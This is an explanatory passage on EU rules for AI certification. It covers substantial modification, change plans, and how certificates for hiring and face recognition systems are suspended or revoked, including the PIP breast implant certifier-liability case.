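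Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider and need its own conformity assessment.

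It is less clear whether smaller changes require a new assessment. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Schnurr leaves both cases open. It would be reasonable to hold the vendor responsible for any cut-off setting it offers, since it could have tested the whole range before sale.

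After a customer takes over as provider, the original provider must still give the customer the information, technical access and other help needed to comply. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is more useful to the supplier of a general chatbot than to HireRank, whose tool is already high-risk. The European Union added breaches of this duty to the offences punishable by fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

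A customer can also become a provider without altering any software. If a company connects a general-purpose chatbot to a program that ranks CVs, Schnurr considers the company the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The company's status is less clear if HR staff only use the chatbot to summarise CVs, or to compare candidates whom they then rank themselves.

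The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could place responsibility on the chatbot's supplier instead. Under the draft, if a supplier presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of the system's intended purpose. The system is then high-risk from the start, so a customer who puts it to one of those uses has not changed its purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's advertisements show the chatbot ranking applicants. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, but this passage gives suppliers a strong reason to state clearly which uses they exclude.

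### Older systems lose their exemption when the design changes

The exemption for systems already on the market ends for a system when its design changes significantly. The provider must then comply with all the relevant rules, including those on conformity assessment, according to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment. If HireRank sells version 4.2 before 2 December 2027 and replaces the language model in 2028, the new version will probably not be exempt.

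Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes in their designs" rather than "substantial modification". The original Act's preamble describes the two concepts as equivalent in substance, but applying the same test is difficult. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no official record of which changes its provider planned. A change of purpose is also hard to classify, because a company can put software to a new use without changing its design.

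Extending the exemption to later units of the same model makes sense for lifts, which are separate machines, but it is unclear what counts as a "unit" of HireRank's tool, because every customer uses the same copy on the same servers.

The rule also gives providers a reason not to improve old systems. HireRank might discover that version 4.2 marks down older applicants and hesitate to replace the model, because that would bring the tool under the full requirements. Guidelines could reduce this problem by listing repairs that do not end the exemption. EU medical device law has a similar transitional rule, and its guidance includes a flowchart and examples of software changes that do and do not end the exemption.

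### American medical devices: the regulator approves the plan

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan contain:

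- a description of the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the protocol controls those risks

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two additional scanner models. The protocol could require a test on 1,000 scans not used in training, and permit release only if the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds and raises no more false alarms than before. If the new version found 94%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Teaching the software to detect tumours would also fall outside the plan, because that would be a new intended use.

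The main difference from the AI Act is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while HireRank's plan needs no outside approval. A notified body's review of a biometric system is closer to the FDA's review, but the Act doesn't specify the tests a plan must include.

American law also prevents a gradual loss of quality from spreading between products. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, so a competitor cannot rely on a later version that the FDA never reviewed.

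There is little public evidence on how well these plans work, partly because a manufacturer that follows its plan files no new application. The FDA's public summaries therefore describe the changes a manufacturer is allowed to make, but seldom the ones it has made. A count of approved plans would measure manufacturers' interest in them, but not whether updated devices stayed safe.

### Data protection certificates: the law can change too

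Under ISO/IEC 17065, a client must tell its certifier without delay about changes that might affect its conformity. Clause 7.10 requires the certifier to consider such changes and decide on appropriate action, which can include a new evaluation, a new decision or a revised certificate. When the scheme's own requirements change, the certifier must inform its clients and verify that they have adapted, so a GDPR certificate can need review even if the certified company has changed nothing.

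The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on accreditation also include external changes: amendments to data protection law, certain Commission acts, the Board's decisions and court judgments.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German company, calculates a person's credit score, it is itself making an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on that score. The same reasoning could apply to HireRank's CV scores if employers reject nearly everyone below a cut-off. If CertCo had certified HireRank a month before the ruling, it would then have had to consider whether the certificate still held, even though HireRank's software had not changed.

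| | AI Act, no notified body | AI Act, with a notified body | FDA change plan | GDPR certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews planned changes in advance? | The provider | The notified body, as part of the documentation | The FDA | The certifier, if the scheme provides for it |
| Who judges a later change? | The provider | The notified body, once informed | The manufacturer, using the approved protocol | The certifier, once informed |
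| Can a change in the law alone prompt a review? | Not under the modification test | Not under the modification test | Not under the plan | Yes |

A provider under the AI Act must still comply with new legal requirements that apply to its system. But its certificate can go out of date without a substantial modification to the system.

### Five changes to a face recognition system

Suppose a system called ArenaID compares the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, and a notified body has certified the system. Its technical documentation includes a plan for yearly retraining, a tested range of match thresholds and a camera specification. Whether the stadium may lawfully use ArenaID is a separate question of data protection law.

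| Change | Likely answer | Where the law is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new images | No new assessment if the plan covers it and the results stay within its limits | Whether the provider must report each planned retraining |
| New match threshold | No new assessment within the tested range; probably one outside it | How large an increase in errors "affects" compliance |
| New camera type | No new assessment if it meets the specification; probably one for infrared cameras | Whether a stadium that installs unapproved cameras modifies the system or misuses it |
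| Swapped base model | Usually a new assessment | Whether a plan can cover a model that did not exist when the provider wrote it |
| New use | A new assessment, unless the use is prohibited | How far a use may expand within the same high-risk category |

Retraining can lower a system's overall error rate while raising the rate for one group. If the overall rate fell from 3% to 2.5% but the rate for women over sixty rose from 4% to 6%, a plan with only an overall limit would allow the release. Limits for each group could stop it, so the notified body should insist on them when it first examines the plan.

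Changing the **threshold** can matter more than adding new code, even though it may be a single number on a settings page. Suppose 20,000 people attend a match, and a lower threshold raises the share of innocent visitors whom ArenaID flags from 0.01% to 0.1%. Security staff would then stop about 20 innocent people per match instead of two. The stadium might still consider the change an improvement, because it would also catch more banned supporters. If the stadium found a way to set a threshold outside the tested range, it could become the provider under Article 25.

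**Cameras.** Replacing a broken camera with a sharper one of the same kind is maintenance, though the provider should check that the error rates still hold. Infrared images look different from those the provider tested the model on, so the old results are weak evidence of how well it handles them. If the stadium installs infrared cameras on its own initiative, it may have modified the system's intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions, and so become the provider. Or it may have misused the system, in which case it has broken its duty to follow the instructions but ArenaID's maker remains the provider. The first reading seems better for a permanent installation and the second for a single evening's mistake.

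When a provider replaces the base model, almost every accuracy figure in the documentation still describes the old one. A plan for such a change could set tests that any replacement must pass, but tests chosen for one model may miss another's weaknesses. The notified body might accept a supplement to the certificate if the new model is a minor release from the same family. For a different model, it should require a new assessment.

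**New use.** If the provider started selling ArenaID to spot angry supporters from their facial expressions, that would be emotion recognition, a different high-risk use for which the notified body would need another designation code. Searching for lost children is harder to classify because it is still remote biometric identification, and Schnurr finds the Act ambiguous about such expansions. A new assessment would be safer, since the system would have to recognise children, whose faces change quickly. If the police wanted to search the crowd live for suspects, the Act's ban on real-time identification for law enforcement in public places would apply, with narrow exceptions, even if the system had a new certificate.

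### When a supplier updates the base model

HireRank rents its language model, so another company may make the largest change to its tool. The definition of substantial modification applies regardless of who makes the change. If the supplier replaces the model and applicants' scores shift, HireRank may need a new assessment of a system it didn't knowingly alter. A literal reading of Article 25 could even make the supplier the tool's provider, because it is a "third party" that modified the tool. This would be strange if the supplier didn't know HireRank was using its model for hiring.

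The Act divides the relevant duties among several companies:

| Who | What the Act requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Keep its documentation for system builders up to date; agree in writing with HireRank on information, access and help | The Act sets no notice period for updates |
| HireRank | Monitor the tool's performance after sale and reassess it after a substantial modification | It may not notice a silent change |
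| Employer | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and report risks | It sees scores but not the model |

Schnurr finds that the Act has few rules on how these companies should notify one another about changes. A customer that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider, and a supplier with thousands of API customers can hardly monitor what each of them builds. The Digital Omnibus introduced fines for failing to meet the duties in Article 25(4), which include having a written agreement. But an agreement could technically comply and still allow updates at a day's notice.

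It is also unclear whether a supplier can avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses. Such a ban can release the supplier from helping a customer that turns the supplier's system into a high-risk one, but Schnurr points out that Article 25(4), which covers component suppliers, has no matching exemption. A supplier that forbids hiring uses might therefore still have to assist HireRank under Article 25(4).

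Even a planned and well-tested update can cause problems in other systems that rely on the updated one. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for its alarms after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives risk scores that its own provider never tested it with, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither provider has clearly made a substantial modification, so no rule plainly requires anyone to reassess the combination.

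HireRank can deal with much of this by contract. It should rent a fixed version of the model and require the supplier to give notice before retiring the model or changing it, its filters or its hidden instructions. The notice period must be longer than a reassessment. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and HireRank needs 90 to test a replacement and update its documentation, HireRank will have no assessed version to offer for 30 days. If it cannot get these terms, it could run an openly available model on its own servers, where the weights change only when HireRank changes them.

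HireRank should also check that the supplier keeps its promise, for example by scoring the same invented CVs every night. If many of the scores suddenly changed, HireRank would have reason to question the supplier before employers reject anyone because of the new scores.

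## How is an attestation suspended or revoked, and who finds out?

If a certified system no longer meets the requirements because of a change or a hidden fault, somebody has to cancel the certificate and tell the people who rely on it. EU law regulates cancellation in detail but does much less to make sure customers hear about it.

### Who can cancel a certificate

Under Article 44 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the high-risk requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The response must be proportionate. If a face recognition system failed only in poor light, for example, the notified body might restrict the certificate to well-lit entrances. The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must be able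 to appeal. The article does not specify whether an appeal postpones a suspension.

Article 44 also doesn't mention certificates that a notified body should never have issued, for instance because the provider falsified its tests. An older EU directive on medical devices covered that case in an otherwise very similar sentence. A notified body could probably still withdraw such a certificate, since the system fails the requirements today, but a provider might contest the withdrawal on appeal.

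The GDPR covers both cases. Under *Article 42 Certification*, the certifier or the data protection authority must withdraw a certificate if the requirements "are not or are no longer met". The article includes no deadline for corrections, although a certification scheme can add milder steps such as suspension. Article 58(2)(h) also lets the authority order a certifier to withdraw a certificate, so CertCo could not protect HireRank by refusing to act.

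The certifier decides whether to suspend or withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it must suspend the certificate if, for example, the management system has failed seriously or persistently, or the client refuses surveillance audits. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the client doesn't resolve the problem in time, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope.

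The consequences of losing a certificate depend on whether the law requires it. If a biometric system needs a certificate from a notified body, its provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market without one. HireRank's certificates are voluntary, so it could lose all of them and keep selling its tool.

### When the certifier loses its own authority

Problems with the issuer can also cast doubt on a certificate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* sets out what happens when a notified body stops work or loses its designation. A national notifying authority that has reason to think a body no longer qualifies or is neglecting its duties must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. The authority then restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

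The notified body must inform the affected providers within 10 days, even though it may have lost its designation for neglecting its duties. The authority must make sure somebody keeps the body's files and that regulators in any member state can see them on request. Within three months, it must also report on how the change in designation affects existing certificates. If the body issued any of them improperly, the authority must order it to suspend or withdraw them.

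Other certificates can remain valid under these conditions:

| What happens to the notified body | Condition for keeping certificates valid | How long they stay valid |
|---|---|---|
| It stops work by choice | Another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems | Nine months, during which the new body must fully assess them |
| The authority suspends or restricts its designation | The authority confirms within a month that there is no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem; or it confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates meanwhile, and a capable body monitors the existing ones | While the suspension or restriction lasts |
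| The authority withdraws its designation | An authority in the provider's country confirms that there is no risk, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility and completes its assessment within 12 months | Nine months, with possible extensions of three months at a time |

"Risk" here means risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A notified body that plans to stop work must give at least a year's notice. If a suspended body can't monitor its existing certificates, each provider has three months to confirm that another body has temporarily taken over the monitoring.

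When a notified body loses its designation, a certificate it issued can expire before the new body's assessment is due. Suppose the notified body for ArenaID, the stadium's face recognition system, loses its designation on 1 January. ArenaID's certificate can stay valid until 1 October, but the new body has until the following 1 January to finish its assessment. Unless the authority extends the certificate, ArenaID could have no valid certificate for three months even if everyone meets their deadlines. The extensions may not exceed "12 months in total", which could refer to the extensions alone or to the whole period of validity.

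Finding a replacement may also be difficult, because all of the failed body's clients will be looking for one at the same time, possibly in a market with few notified bodies.

A government might also hesitate to act against a certifier in its own country. Under the European Commission's *Article 37*, the Commission can investigate a notified body itself and ask the member state to take corrective measures. If the member state doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation.

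### Who hears about a cancellation

| What is cancelled | Who must receive the news | Who may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act certificate | The provider, the notifying authority and the other notified bodies | Customers with a saved copy |
| Notified body's designation | The Commission, the other member states and the affected providers | The providers' customers |
| GDPR certificate | The holder and the data protection authority | Customers, unless they check the scheme's registry |
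| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The client, and CertSearch if it lists the certificate | Customers who neither search nor ask |

Article 45 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. For certificates they have issued, they need to share information only on request. This makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system to a second notified body without mentioning the rejection.

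Customers get less information. Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to correct a system that does not conform and, where applicable, to inform the organisations using it. But this duty depends on the provider accepting that something is wrong, which a provider appealing against a suspension may not do. The EU database of high-risk systems will show a certificate's number and expiry date, but the Act does not require an entry for suspension. By contrast, EU medical device law requires notified bodies to enter suspended and withdrawn certificates in a public database. The Digital Omnibus left the AI Act's rules on cancellation and notification unchanged.

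A customer who saved a PDF of the certificate is the least likely to find out that it has been suspended or withdrawn. CertCo doesn't know who has a copy, and the PDF still shows the original expiry date. HireRank must stop advertising a withdrawn ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that requirement doesn't oblige it to contact everyone who received one. An employer can protect itself by requiring HireRank, in the purchase contract, to report any suspension within a few days.

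### One bit per certificate

A signed credential can solve the PDF problem if the employer's software checks it regularly. The credential's status field gives the address of a published list and a position in it. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a W3C standard, defines the list as a long string of bits, one for each credential. If HireRank's certificate has position 40,213, the employer's software downloads the list, checks its signature and reads that bit. In a revocation list, the bit is 1 if the issuer has revoked the credential and 0 if not.

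Revocation is permanent but suspension is reversible, so a credential can have separate positions in a revocation list and a suspension list. A 1 at either position does not by itself show why CertCo revoked or suspended the credential. CertCo might have revoked HireRank's credential because somebody stole CertCo's signing key, in which case HireRank may still meet every requirement.

The list must have at least 131,072 positions, even if the issuer has issued only a few credentials. A list of that minimum length takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if most of the bits are 0.

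The list's length protects privacy. If each certificate had its own status page, CertCo could see who looked up HireRank and when, and might learn that a particular bank was thinking of buying the tool. When everyone downloads the same list, CertCo can see that somebody wants to check a certificate, but not which one. Empty positions on the list add no protection, so if CertCo has issued only 12 certificates, each download must concern one of those 12, a weakness Longley and colleagues acknowledge.

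The standard allows another organisation to publish the list, so an accreditation body could combine the certificates of many certifiers in one list. This would improve privacy and keep the list online if CertCo closed.

Longley and colleagues also warn that anyone who has seen a person's credential can keep checking its status. For a company's certificate, this is an advantage, because an employer can check HireRank's bit every night without asking anyone.

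The main drawback is delay, because a verifier may be using an old copy of the list. To reduce traffic and hide who is checking, the standard encourages verifiers to store copies and issuers to distribute the list through networks that also store them. An optional field specifies how long software should use a copy before looking for a new one, but the standard sets no maximum. The holder of a credential can also supply a signed copy, so after a suspension HireRank could give an employer last week's list if it had not expired. Employers should therefore download the latest list themselves.

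An issuer can also make old versions of the list available. If a rejected applicant later sued, a court could then establish whether the certificate was in force on the day of the rejection.

### From a fault to a failed check

Suppose an update causes ArenaID to flag 20 innocent visitors per match instead of two. Its notified body has issued a signed credential, and the stadium's software checks the credential once a week. With invented but plausible intervals, the news could travel like this:

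| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The notified body's tests reveal the fault |
| 7 | It confirms the result and gives the provider 30 days to correct the fault |
| 37 | The deadline passes without a correction |
| 42 | The notified body suspends the certificate and informs the authorities |
| 43 | It changes the bit and publishes a new list |
| 44 | The last stored copies of the old list expire |
| 51 | The stadium's weekly check fails, at the latest |

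After the decision to suspend, the longest delay is:

**Time to publish + life of stored copies + time between checks**

Here that is 1 + 1 + 7, or nine days. If stored copies expired after an hour and the stadium checked every day, the delay would fall to about two days, but the stadium would still learn of the suspension more than six weeks after the tests. Most of the time goes into confirming the fault and waiting for a correction. Article 44 lets the notified body choose the deadline for correction, so the body can save far more time by setting a short deadline for a serious fault than by publishing its list more often.

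With one match a week, security staff would stop about 126 extra people over seven matches. The failed check does not switch the cameras off, so someone at the stadium has to receive the warning and have the authority to act on it. The stadium also has to decide in advance what to do if the list is unavailable. If its software assumes the attestation is still valid when the list is missing, a suspension could go unnoticed.

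### The breast implants that kept their certificates

There appears to be no public record of anyone withdrawing a certificate for an AI system, and no public count of withdrawn data protection certificates. The best-documented case is from medical devices, and in it the notified body should have acted but did not.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court for civil cases, sets out the facts. From October 2002, PIP filled implants with a different gel from the one in its certified design. TÜV still issued or renewed certificates in 2004, 2007 and 2009.

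TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they knew an audit was coming. Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, and the health ministry later recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution.

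In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the other gel from its computer records but had not added fake purchases of the approved one, so an auditor who compared the purchasing records with production would have seen that something was wrong.

### Can victims sue the certifier?

PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection. Its insurance paid at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The women therefore looked for a defendant that could pay, and many sued TÜV.

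One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany. The lower courts rejected her claim, partly because they considered regular announced visits sufficient when nothing seemed suspicious. Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had to be alert and, if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, take all necessary steps to find out whether its certificate could stand. They had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. The court also held that notified bodies act to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law decides when those people can claim compensation. The directive required notified bodies to have liability insurance, but the court held that this requirement alone did not give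 victims a right to sue.

A commercial court in Toulon, France, found TÜV liable in 2013, according to justice.fr (2021). An appeal court reversed that judgment, but the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in a separate case in 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000.

The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties. TÜV had argued that it had to compare gel purchases with production only if it already had signs of a problem. The court replied that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and that the mismatch between purchases and production was itself such a sign. The mismatch justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

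TÜV's French sister company, which carried out audits as a subcontractor, was liable too. In a second ruling the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation noted that the subcontractor's auditors had played down the faults they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grown closer to PIP. The court also allowed claims from women outside the EU, because people there trust the CE marking too, and from women whose only injury was anxiety about their implants.

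The courts found it harder to decide when TÜV should have acted. The date matters because a notified body can hardly be responsible for implants sold before it had reason to intervene. The Aix court had made TÜV liable for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. In the other case, the Paris appeal court had held that TÜV had no duty to make unannounced visits before September 2006, even though there were earlier warning signs. The Cour de cassation found both positions contradictory and overturned those parts of the judgments.

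In February 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each in compensation, with an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In two further rulings in 2024, the Cour de cassation confirmed that the certifier could be liable for failing to make the inspections that the circumstances called for (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

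### What this means for AI certifiers

The Court of Justice based the duty to be alert largely on the directive's rule about suspending and withdrawing certificates. Article 44 of the AI Act closely resembles that rule, so notified bodies for AI will probably have the same duty. The Act also requires them to carry liability insurance but does not give injured people a right to sue, so a visitor whom ArenaID wrongly flagged would again depend on national law.

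For AI, the equivalent of PIP's purchasing records could be a version hash that no longer matches the audited one, or a series of complaints from one group of users. A certifier might decide it is safer to collect less monitoring data, since a warning it ignored could later be used against it in court. The French rulings only partly reduce this temptation, because they hold a certifier responsible for warning signs in records it has checked, but one that never collects the data may still be able to argue that it had no warning.
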